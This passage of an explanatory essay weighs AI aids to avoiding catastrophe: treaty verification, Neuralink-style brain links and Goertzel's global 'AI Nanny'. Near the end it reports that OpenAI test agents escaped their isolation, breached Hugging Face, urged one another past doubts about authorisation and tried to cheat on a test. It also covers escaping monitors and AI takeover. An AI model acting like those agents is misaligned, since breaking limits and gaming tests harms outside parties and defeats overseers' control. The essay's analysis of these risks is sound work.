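4. The host country gives it access to secret records, cameras or sensors.
5. The system reports one of the agreed answers, and the host erases the rest under supervision.

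The questions have to be fixed in advance. If inspectors could keep asking whether a country had fewer than some number of missiles, they could halve the possibilities with each answer and find an exact number between 1 and 2,048 after 11 answers.

Both governments also need to trust the machine. The host might worry that the inspecting government had hidden a way for the machine to leak secrets, perhaps through the timing of its answers. The inspecting government might worry that the host had fed the machine false records or found an image that made it overlook a missile launcher. A large neural network is particularly hard to check, because experts can read all its numbers without knowing how it will respond to every input. A smaller program that performs one agreed calculation would be less capable but easier to trust.

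Part of verifying nuclear disarmament can be done without AI. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston published a method in *Nature* for checking whether a nuclear warhead is genuine without revealing its design. Inspectors first need one warhead they believe is real, perhaps because they chose it at random from a deployed missile. They then compare it with a warhead that the host country wants to count towards its disarmament.

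The test fires neutrons through each warhead into a set of detectors. Suppose a real warhead would add 300 counts to one detector. To hide that number, the host secretly preloads the detector with 700 counts, so a real warhead brings it to 1,000. The host preloads each detector so that a real warhead would bring it to the same total. If the warhead is real, the inspectors see only equal numbers, apart from random noise. A fake that added 250 counts to that first detector would leave it at 950.

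A dishonest host could load 750 counts to disguise the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the known warhead. If the host has prepared one set for a fake, the inspectors have an even chance of using it on the real warhead, where it will read 1,050. The host's chance of escaping detection in all five of five such tests is 1 in 32. Researchers later tested the principle on metal cubes instead of warheads.

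This method has a narrow use. It can't be used to find a warhead in a secret tunnel or determine whether a laboratory is designing a virus. AI might help with those problems because they involve large amounts of varied information, but no arms control treaty is publicly known to rely on an AI inspector that examines one side's secrets and reports only a verdict. The warhead method is at least evidence that rivals can verify some things without trusting each other, which weakens the claim that only AI could make such verification possible.

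Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that a sufficiently reliable AI could even enforce parts of a treaty. That would make promises more credible, but a false accusation could trigger a punishment before anyone had investigated. For a nuclear treaty, AI enforcement would bring back much of the danger of Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode.

### Who gets the tools

The same tools could help a small group to take or keep power. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge this and consider tools for making binding commitments especially risky. A government could use one to make a threat it could not withdraw, then demand concessions. Its rivals might race to do so first. People might also bind themselves permanently to a bad decision.

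Qureshi answers that truly malicious people are uncommon, so better understanding and coordination should usually do more good than harm. Persson and Savulescu would reply that a few such people are enough to cause a catastrophe. A faction planning a coup could use forecasts to learn which generals would resist, negotiation software to hold its allies together and a persuasive AI to win over the public. Its members would not need to be unusually cruel, and they might sincerely believe that the country needed them.

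Qureshi therefore wants many people and institutions to have the tools, so that no group gains a large advantage. Access may already be unequal. Veniamin Veselovsky, a founder of the forecasting startup Preseen, told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate consumer prediction markets and that he was a little scared Russia or China might have better systems. Sharing a forecasting system with the public would reduce the advantage of those who already had one but also help the rare person who wanted to plan an attack.

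The danger that one side will gain a private advantage is greater with some tools than with others. A government gains most from accurate forecasts of a rival's next move when the rival has no similar system, so it has a reason to keep its own secret. An AI system that checks compliance with a treaty is useful only if both sides understand and accept it, so it is harder to exploit in this way. However, verification tools are further from being ready and offer less profit to companies that might build them.

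## Joining brains to computers

Forecasting systems and AI inspectors remain separate from the people who use them. Elon Musk and Sam Altman have argued that people will need a much closer connection to AI. Musk founded Neuralink, which makes brain implants, in 2016, and Altman runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both expect AI to become more intelligent than humans and want people to join with it so that they can keep up.

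Altman wrote in his 2017 blog post *The Merge* that superhuman AI will arrive unless people destroy themselves first. He argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He called a merger between humans and AI "probably our best-case scenario" because it would put everyone on one team. He thought it could take the form of electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot.

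Musk thinks the main obstacle is the slow connection between people and computers, which relies on people's fingers. In a 2018 interview, he said Neuralink's long-term purpose was a fast link that would let people be "symbiotic with AI". Licklider had used the same word in 1960 for a partnership between people and computers that didn't require surgery.

Their case combines three claims: that a faster link would improve people's judgement, that it would keep AI under the control of human wishes, and that it would arrive in time. Each needs its own evidence, because a fast link could still carry bad decisions, and one that worked perfectly could arrive too late.

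### From neurons to commands

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or sends signals to it, so that a person can work with a computer directly. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The electrodes pick up spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons produce. Paralysed people still produce spikes when they try to move a hand.

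Software called a decoder learns which patterns of spikes go with which intended movements. Suppose a neuron fires 20 times a second at rest, 30 times when a man tries to move his hand to the right and 10 times when he tries to move it to the left. If the decoder counts 25 spikes in a second, it moves the cursor to the right at half speed. One neuron is too noisy to rely on, so the decoder combines many. Averaging 100 similar neurons with independent noise makes the noise ten times smaller, but making it ten times smaller again would take 10,000 neurons.

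The signals also change over time, so the decoder needs regular recalibration. This took Neuralink's participants about 55 minutes a week on average, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained its software on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut the time to about ten minutes a week for some participants.

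Other decoders turn attempted speech into text or a synthetic voice. In a test of a recent prototype, a man who could no longer move or speak thought the words "Hey Neuralink" and described a task, and Musk's AI system Grok took control of his computer to carry it out. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one person has tested the prototype and that Neuralink has not published detailed figures on its speed or reliability.

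### The trials so far

*Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (Santhosh, 2026) gives the company's total for January 2026. Seven of those participants had their operations in London, according to *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre). By November the company counted more than 30. The implant is still experimental, but *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had just allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage study that could support an application to sell the device.

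Participants have used their implants to move cursors, type, study and make digital art. One fed himself with a robotic arm. These are large gains for people with paralysis, whether or not merging with AI is a good idea.

The implants have also had faults. Many threads came loose in the brain of the first participant, Noland Arbaugh, and 80 to 85 per cent of his electrodes stopped working properly, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Musk estimated that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes provided signals. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a summary of the company's publications, says that signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink changed its methods.

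Neuralink said in January that it had recorded no serious adverse events related to the device, so it evidently did not count Arbaugh's loose threads as one. Even if that count is accepted, a record of no such events among 21 people is compatible with a risk of up to 13 per cent for each person, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A paralysed patient might reasonably accept that risk, but a healthy president would have much less to gain from the implant.

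### Ten bits a second

A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so ten bits can pick out one option from 1,024. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about ten bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about ten bits a second.

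Slow fingers don't seem to explain the limit. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube, then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 bits a second, before making any moves.

The table compares such rates with those of brain implants. It converts words into bits as for the typist and does not lower the rates to account for errors.

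| Task | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting, academic study (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, academic study (2023) | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Attempted speech, one Neuralink participant | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Mouse, able-bodied people, according to Neuralink | – | 8–10 |
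| Keyboard, expert typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Cursor, Neuralink's record | – | 11.3 |

The two academic studies appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature*, while the Neuralink figures are the company's own. Cursor rates depend on the task, so they aren't strictly comparable with the typing rates or with results from other laboratories. At 75 words a minute, the error rate was 5.8 per cent in the participant's first week, according to the Russian-language report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). If that is the share of wrong words and the errors are independent, about 70 per cent of 20-word messages would contain at least one error.

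Zheng and Meister predicted that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about ten bits a second, and joked that he could just use a telephone. Neuralink's record fits the prediction so far. Musk disagrees, and in October 2026 he promised that the output of Neuralink's device would "vastly exceed" the fastest speech or typing within a few years, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026).

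The figure of ten is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about five bits a second for memorising binary digits to 39 for speech and up to 50 for recognising objects. Matt Angle, who runs the rival implant company Paradromics, puts the limit at under 50 in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking might have much higher rates. With a limit of 50, a link could be five times as fast as typing, but not thousands of times as fast.

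More electrodes may not raise the limit on how quickly a person can make choices. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes the data a device can record, the brain states that software can recognise in the data, and the messages that a person has chosen and confirmed. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims over 200 bits a second for its device, but that benchmark measures the equipment and does not show that a person can make choices that quickly. Jiang accepts that a faster stream of thought could exist inside the brain, since existing estimates come from people using their bodies, but nobody has yet measured one.

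The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar objection about input in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eyes already send the brain far more data than it can consciously use, and a large region of the brain is devoted to interpreting that data. Sending more through an implant would do little good unless the rest of the brain could make sense of it faster. Zheng and Meister's estimate applies to output too, so it would still be a problem for Musk if he replied that he is mainly worried about output.

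### One decision with a tenfold faster link

Suppose a president has ten minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. She asks three questions of 20 words each, chooses one of eight options and gives an order of 140 words. If she communicates at ten bits a second, a link ten times as fast would save her at most the following time.

| Step | Information | Time at 10 bits a second | Time at 100 bits a second |
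|---|---|---|---|
| Asking three questions | 300 bits | 30 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Choosing an option | 3 bits | 0.3 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| Giving the order | 700 bits | 70 seconds | 7 seconds |

If she could think of the words ten times as fast, she would save about 90 seconds. She would still spend the other eight minutes or so listening, waiting for information and making up her mind. The 90 seconds could be valuable if she used them to wait for a radar report, but she could save most of that time without surgery by having staff prepare the order.

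The president's choice takes only three bits to send. If she wrongly believes that the attack is real, a faster link would let her send the wrong choice sooner. It would not change her bias, aggression or narrow concern, which moral enhancement at least aims to correct.

Supporters of brain-computer links could reply that the connected AI would correct a user's mistakes. The improvement would then come from the AI's advice, which the user could also read on a screen. The user would still have to know when to overrule that advice, and people with AI advisers often judge this badly.

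Speed could also remove a chance to reconsider. Jiang points out that people often prepare an action and then cancel it. Suppose the president thinks about launching 100 times during a crisis without deciding to, and the decoder has an independent 1 per cent chance of mistaking each thought for an order. The chance of at least one false order is about 63 per cent. Asking her to confirm each order would reduce that to about 1 per cent, if the decoder's errors on the confirmation were equally rare and independent. Confirmation would take time, but the delay would also let her reconsider.

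### Has any implant improved judgement?

Tesla Mag lists the aims of Neuralink's trials as safety, control of computers and robotic arms, and the restoration of speech. Better scores on those tasks show that participants can carry out their choices more easily, but the trials weren't designed to test whether they make better choices.

Implants that send electricity into the brain provide more direct evidence. In 2007, Michael Frank and colleagues reported that deep brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, made patients less likely to slow down when choosing between two similarly good options. In a later experiment, Ishita Basu and colleagues stimulated the brains of people who already had electrodes implanted for epilepsy. The participants responded faster in a task with conflicting information, without making more mistakes.

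These studies show that an implant can change how people decide, for better or worse. But ignoring a distraction on a screen is a small part of judgement, and neither study tested whether people became less suspicious of an enemy or more concerned about strangers. No known study has shown that an implant can improve judgement in these ways.

### Staying in control of the AI

A faster link might still be worth having if it kept AI under human control, but computers can keep getting faster. Someone who communicates at ten bits a second can make at most ten yes-or-no decisions a second. If an AI makes 1,000 such decisions a second, she can settle at most 1 per cent of them, or 10 per cent with a link ten times as fast. If the AI's speed then doubled every year, her share would fall back to 1 per cent in a little over three years.

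People control powerful systems mostly by setting goals and limits, which takes very little information. In the Grok prototype, for example, the man gave a short instruction and left the details to the AI. This works only if the AI follows instructions faithfully. Hudson (2017), in *We're not in the merge*, objected that Altman's argument assumes "the machines will want to bring us with them". Connecting a brain to an AI that has its own aims does not change those aims. If the AI already does what people want, the conflict that Altman feared has much less reason to occur.

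Some apparent gains in speed could reduce a person's control. Suppose an AI drafts eight replies of 100 words each and a minister picks one by thought. Her choice supplies three bits of information, while the reply contains about 500, so more than 99 per cent of it comes from the AI. She would also have to read all eight drafts to know what she was choosing between, which would make the process slower than it appears.

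The best argument for using implants to control AI is that they could detect disapproval. Jiang says a more capable device might pick up error signals, emotions and fatigue. An AI might then stop when its user's brain reacted to a mistake, before she could say anything. But her first reaction might be wrong, and an AI trained to avoid such reactions might learn to hide its mistakes from her.

### Hacking and manipulation

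The brain signals that could help an AI obey its user could also help someone else influence her. A rival who obtained them during a negotiation might learn which threat frightened her and which concession she was ready to accept. The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients as Elon Musk Continues Push* reports unresolved questions about privacy and who will control data from brain implants.

An attacker who altered the decoder could change a user's commands. If the implant only recorded signals, she could notice the change on her screen and correct it. A device that also stimulated the brain would be more dangerous, because an attacker might alter her mood or attention, and she might think the change was her own. Engineers could require a spoken confirmation for important orders and fit a switch that disconnects the device, but neither would help much if she did not know anything was wrong.

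People can be manipulated without being hacked. As evidence that the merger had begun, Altman said that phones "control us" and that social media determines how people feel. He admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. If he is right, a closer connection could give the companies that run AI systems more influence over their users, which is the opposite of what the merger is supposed to achieve.

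### Would the person survive?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether someone who merged with AI would still exist afterwards. Many supporters of merging think a person is a pattern of information that could continue in a computer. But a large enhancement would change that pattern, perhaps so much that the result would be a different person. Copying creates another problem, because if a computer could run one copy of a woman's mind, it could run two, and they could not both be her.

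A supporter could reply that people survive gradual changes all the time. A woman of 60 has very different memories and abilities from the girl she was at six. Schneider's objection is therefore weak against an implant that lets someone control a cursor, because it leaves almost all of the brain unchanged. The objection is much stronger against replacing healthy brain tissue with chips, because nobody knows how much of it a person could lose and still survive, or whether the chips would be conscious.

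If the person did not survive, the merger would be a form of replacement. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* similarly objects that even Altman's good outcome would mean that humanity disappears. Altman presented a successful merger as the alternative to fading away, so they disagree partly about whether the merged descendants would count as human. He has since described his aims more modestly. The Nation (2026) quotes him as saying in May that OpenAI wants to build tools to "augment and elevate people, not entities to replace them".

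### How soon it could arrive

Neuralink has repeatedly fallen behind its own plans. According to ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans, the company showed investors plans for 11 implants in 2024 and 27 in 2025, but completed three and 16. It had planned a total of 117 by the end of 2026, but in November it reported only "30+". Becker's Hospital Review's *Elon Musk* reported that Musk had also promised high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. Neuralink plans to explore implants for healthy people only after showing that they are safe for patients, according to Contrary Research.

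Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which announced in January 2026 that it had raised about $250 million from investors including OpenAI. The company aims to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes, and to send and receive information using methods such as ultrasound, without placing implants in brain tissue. If this worked, it could remove one of the main obstacles to widespread use. But the announcement described a research programme, and the company had not yet shown that its methods could carry useful information safely in people.

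The time a merger would need depends on its purpose. Improving the decisions of the leaders who control nuclear weapons would take only a few dozen implants, if implants could improve decisions. Altman's single team would have to include almost everyone. If the number of users started at 30 and doubled every year, it would take 18 years to reach eight million, about one person in a thousand. During those years, early users would have an advantage over everyone else if the technology worked as promised. Governments might then race to give it to their own officials and soldiers first, so a merger meant to prevent conflict between people and machines could start one between groups of people.

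## Handing decisions to a global AI

The most radical form of the argument would have a single AI with power over everyone prevent disasters by force, whereas merging humans with machines would leave people at least partly in charge. Supporters can point out that leaders may ignore an AI adviser and that treaties don't stop terrorists, while a global AI might restrain both. It might also end an arms race between two unbiased governments, since neither could build the weapon in secret.

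### The AI Nanny

Goertzel (2011), an AI researcher, described such a system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* He expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage with less money and skill, while governments fell further behind in monitoring them. He thought nobody could stop technology from advancing. If the United States gave up AI and synthetic biology, for example, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity. He also hoped for a "Singularity", a transformation of life by machines far more intelligent than people, but thought nobody yet knew how to bring one about safely. The system would act as a temporary guardian, keeping the world under control while people worked on that problem.

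The AI Nanny would exceed human intelligence by roughly as much as humans exceed apes, which Goertzel considered a modest lead. It would draw on surveillance systems all over the world and control a vast number of robots, as well as robot factories, self-driving cars and the automatic systems in people's homes. Its developers would give it seven goals:

1. Keep its original goals.
2. Avoid rapid changes to its own intelligence.
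3. Hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.
4. Help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of useful goods such as food and housing.
5. Prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals.
6. Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
7. Consider suggestions from thoughtful people that it has misunderstood its goals.

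Goertzel called this a simplified sketch and thought a determined effort could produce a working system in a couple of decades. He didn't like the idea much, and compared it to government, which he also found offensive but necessary. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a version that would permanently prevent the Singularity.

Goertzel thought that one party could impose the system on everyone else, or that the most powerful governments could install it together if they cooperated more closely than they do now. Imposing it might start a war, because a nuclear-armed rival would have a reason to strike before the AI took control. Governments could agree to install it only if they had already overcome much of their failure to coordinate. If they trusted each other enough to let one AI govern them all, they could probably agree to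 the much smaller step of inspecting each other's laboratories.

### Do the seven goals fit together?

Goertzel's Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, and people would rule again only if that successor let them. The successor is also the clearest example of a technology that could threaten the Nanny's ability to pursue its goals. The Nanny would therefore have to block such an AI for most of two centuries and then give it control, and people would have to design the successor without testing it at full strength.

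If nobody had found a safe design by the deadline, the Nanny would still have to hand over control. Goertzel suggested restarting it for another couple of hundred years, but an AI that keeps its original goals would have no instruction to accept an extension.

Other goals could conflict much sooner. Suppose a new gene-editing tool could cure several cancers but would also help someone to make a lethal virus, and 80 per cent of people want it. Banning it would fulfil the Nanny's duty to prevent dangerous technology but violate its duty to respect a strong majority. Developers could rank the goals in advance, but the public could not overrule the AI on the most dangerous technologies if prevention came first, and the AI would have to allow a popular tool that might cause a catastrophe if public opinion did.

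The majority's protection is weak because it depends on the AI's own prediction of what people would think. If a strong majority means two-thirds, the AI could act against the wishes of 60 per cent of the world's people, or nearly five billion. An AI as persuasive as the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could also talk many people out of their objections.

The first and seventh goals are easier to reconcile, since the AI could correct its understanding of a goal without changing the goal. But it would also judge which suggestions were thoughtful. Goertzel admitted that the AI might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded and stick to a mistake.

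### Replacing humanity

In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, a 2011 book chapter, the philosopher Eric Dietrich argues that people should build machines without humans' evolutionary history and then "exit stage left", rather than try to stay in control. He thinks morality requires people to keep improving, but that evolution limits how far they can go. It has given them strong preferences for their relatives, their own group and mating, which he blames for much child abuse, racism and rape. He argues that machines without that history could understand at once that slavery is wrong.

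Like Dietrich, Shiller recommends human extinction, but for a different reason. *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that if artificial creatures could have better lives than people, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to them. Goertzel, by contrast, wanted a machine to protect people from extinction.

Dietrich's case depends on human morality having a fixed limit, but he also describes how whole societies came to reject slavery. Buchanan and Powell would credit better institutions with much of that progress, and it may not have reached its limit. Even if it has, people with serious moral faults can still have lives worth living, and Dietrich needs a further argument that the faults matter more. His proposal also has a practical problem, because if one person in 1,000 refused to disappear, about eight million would remain, and machines as sympathetic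 as Dietrich wants would presumably not force them.

He agrees that intelligence alone doesn't make a machine moral. He thinks a machine as intelligent as a person would almost certainly be conscious, because people are conscious machines. He also thinks it would feel sympathy once it understood that others matter. He is generalizing from the kinds of mind that evolution has produced. A machine with no evolutionary past might still learn to behave badly from its training.

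### When an AI has the wrong goals

Goertzel answered the fear that the Nanny would become a tyrant by arguing that greed and love of power belong to human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. But the Nanny would have a reason to keep power even without loving it, because one of its goals is to prevent threats to its ability to act. Its developers might also choose the wrong goals, since they would face the same bootstrapping problem as the designers of moral enhancement.

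GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* describes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's objection that making the Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of "Friendly AI", meaning a far more intelligent system that keeps good goals as it improves itself. If they are right, people would have to solve most of those problems before building the Nanny, which was meant to give them time to solve them. Goertzel thought the Nanny would be much easier to build because it would not radically redesign itself.

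OpenAI has failed to keep systems much less powerful than a global AI within their limits. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a July test of the hacking skills of the company's AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and communicated through unauthorised channels. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

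The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test, but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the correct answer but believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the attack did not improve their scores.

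One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but gave its goal as a reason to continue. When another paused over a similar worry, a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. This is a warning against relying on the Nanny's "strong inhibitions", because an AI can recognise a limit and still exceed it if it gives its goal more weight.

OpenAI also missed chances to stop the agents. The first message appeared on the message board on 12 May, and one OpenAI team noticed some of the activity later that month. But the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know about the board. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, 68 days after the first message. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs.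 Much of the evidence about those earlier weeks comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research firms METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI was running the agents with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. The agents were also trying to get test answers, so their behaviour doesn't show that an AI would try to rule the world. But such safeguards work because someone outside the AI can watch it and shut it down, whereas the Nanny would control the world's surveillance systems itself.

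In September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision suggests that developers can catch such behaviour before release, though nobody could test how an AI would use full control of the world before giving it that control.

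### Good decisions without authority

Even if the Nanny's goals were right and its decisions excellent, it might have no right to impose them. In his 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms shape how people can take part in decisions. He was writing about software that might, for example, choose whose taxes to audit, and he set aside the idea of an AI seizing power. A global AI would be a much more extreme case.

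Danaher argues that a government may legitimately force people to obey only if they can take part in its decisions and understand the reasons for them, and that algorithms make both harder. His example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts goods wherever there is space. This makes the warehouse more efficient, but very different products sit side by side, and workers can't find anything without the software's directions. If the Nanny closed a laboratory for reasons that were just as hard to follow, the scientists might know that it was trying to prevent an epidemic but be unable to challenge its evidence.

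Supporters could answer that people already obey experts they don't understand. Danaher agrees but sees this as a poor compromise that algorithms could make worse. He accepts that results matter too, and that algorithms might collect taxes more efficiently or treat minorities more fairly than biased officials. Supporters' best reply is that dead people can't take part in any decision, so preventing extinction protects everyone's right to participate later. This argument could justify emergency powers over a few extreme dangers. It is much weaker support for 200 years of general rule, since about eight generations would live under goals that only the first could have helped choose.

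Danaher considers several ways to keep people involved:

- Officials could review the AI's decisions, but the reasoning might be too complex, and the few experts who understood it would gain great power.
- Drugs or implants could improve people's thinking, but a modest improvement would not let them follow a process that uses billions of pieces of data.
- Citizens could record what officials do, but a recording would not explain an algorithm's reasoning.
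- Everyone could have a personal AI to explain the ruling one. In chess, however, the best teams of people and computers tended to be those in which the person deferred to the computer.

He thinks combining review and enhancement is the most promising approach but doubts that the necessary technology will arrive in time. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) treats his argument as the standard case against rule by algorithm. If the Nanny lacked legitimacy, it could also be less safe, because people who rejected its authority would have a reason to sabotage it.

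### Taking decisions back

Goertzel considered what would happen if someone found a fatal flaw in the Nanny soon after it took over, when it was too late to undo the mistake, and his whole answer was "Oops".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people's work. About 60 per cent of US economic output goes to workers. A state also depends on taxpayers, and on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI replaced human workers and soldiers, a government would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. The paper compares this with states that live on oil revenue, which can be less responsive to their citizens because they need little tax from them.

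Such a change could happen without anyone planning it. A company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that gives AI more control, so each has a reason to hand over control if its rivals do. People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI did exactly what its users asked. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft new laws and interpret existing ones, and they might then need more AI to check that work.

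The Nanny would speed up part of this process, because its robots could make human work unnecessary. If people had a 1 per cent chance each year of losing the skills, organisation or equipment they needed to replace the Nanny, the chance that they could still replace it after 200 years would be about 13 per cent.

Supporters of a global AI can reply that much of the danger comes from competition, which a single ruler could end. The AI could also reserve some kinds of work and decisions for people. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that such remedies may only move the problem elsewhere. For instance, if a state supports everyone who loses a job to AI, it gains power over the people who depend on it. People under the Nanny would similarly depend on it having the right goals.

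*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while businesses and armies still needed people, people would keep much of their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI. Rises in these figures could give people warning while they still had time to act, which a sudden handover to a global AI would not.

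### One point of failure

Human governments make many mistakes but rarely all make the same one at once. Suppose each of ten regions has an independent 5 per cent chance of ruining its harvest through bad policy in a given decade, while a single AI running all ten would have a 1 per cent chance of ruining every harvest. On average, 0.5 regions would lose their harvest per decade under human governments and 0.1 under the AI. But the chance of all ten failing together would rise from about one in ten trillion to one in a hundred, and no region would then have food to send to the others.

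A single system can still be safer when one mistake can cause a disaster, as with the AI adviser shared by two rival countries. That supports using a global system for a few dangers, such as engineered viruses, and leaving farming to separate governments. Goertzel's Nanny would have much broader powers.

Several AIs could share power and watch one another. But in July 2026, agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart pooled their discoveries and adopted one another's goals. AIs with similar training might also make the same mistakes, a risk that also applies to language models that advise leaders.

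Anyone who hacked the Nanny, or knew a secret password, could gain control of the world. Goertzel thought its developers would avoid creating such a password, partly because other people might torture them to get it. He also wanted the project to be open, international and democratic, which would let more people look for hidden controls. An open project would still be vulnerable to false data, which could mislead a global AI as easily as it could mislead an automatic retaliation system.

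### Comparing human and AI rule

Let *h* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe under human rule, *e* the chance that a global AI has a fatal flaw when it takes over, and *r* its yearly chance of causing or allowing a catastrophe if it has no such flaw. Over *T* years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is (1 − *h*)ᵀ under human rule and (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)ᵀ under the AI. The table is based on Goertzel's 200 years and on the assumptions that the yearly risks stay constant and that *r* is 0.02 per cent.

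| Yearly risk under human rule | Human risk over 200 years | The AI is safer if its chance of a fatal flaw is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.2% | 33% | 30% |
| 1% | 87% | 86% |

The AI's yearly risk hardly affects the result. With a yearly human risk of 0.2 per cent, making the AI ten times safer would raise the limit only from 30 to 33 per cent. The result depends mainly on whether the danger of human rule over the whole period is greater than the chance that the AI has a fatal flaw at the start. Nobody has measured either. Someone who believes that human rule carries a 1 per cent yearly risk could rationally accept an AI that would probably fail, but if they put the risk at 0.05 per cent, they should demand a very reliable one.

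If ordinary safeguards cut the human risk from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent a year, the limit would fall from 30 to about 15 per cent. The risk under the AI also depends heavily on whether people can correct its flaws. If the AI has a 30 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, but people could find and repair half of all such flaws in time, the total risk under it would fall from 33 to 18 per cent.

Waiting could also lower the total risk. Twenty more years of human rule at 0.2 per cent a year would carry a 4 per cent risk. If research during that time reduced the chance of a fatal flaw from 30 to 20 per cent, the total over the 200 years would fall from 33 to 26 per cent.

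The table treats every catastrophe as equally bad, which favours the AI. People might recover from a nuclear war, but they might never remove a global AI that had gone wrong. Suppose one in ten catastrophes under human rule would be permanent, while every one under the AI would be. A human risk of 0.2 per cent a year would then include a 0.02 per cent risk of permanent disaster, the same as the AI's yearly risk. Any additional chance that the AI had a fatal flaw from the start would make it more likely than people to cause a permanent disaster.
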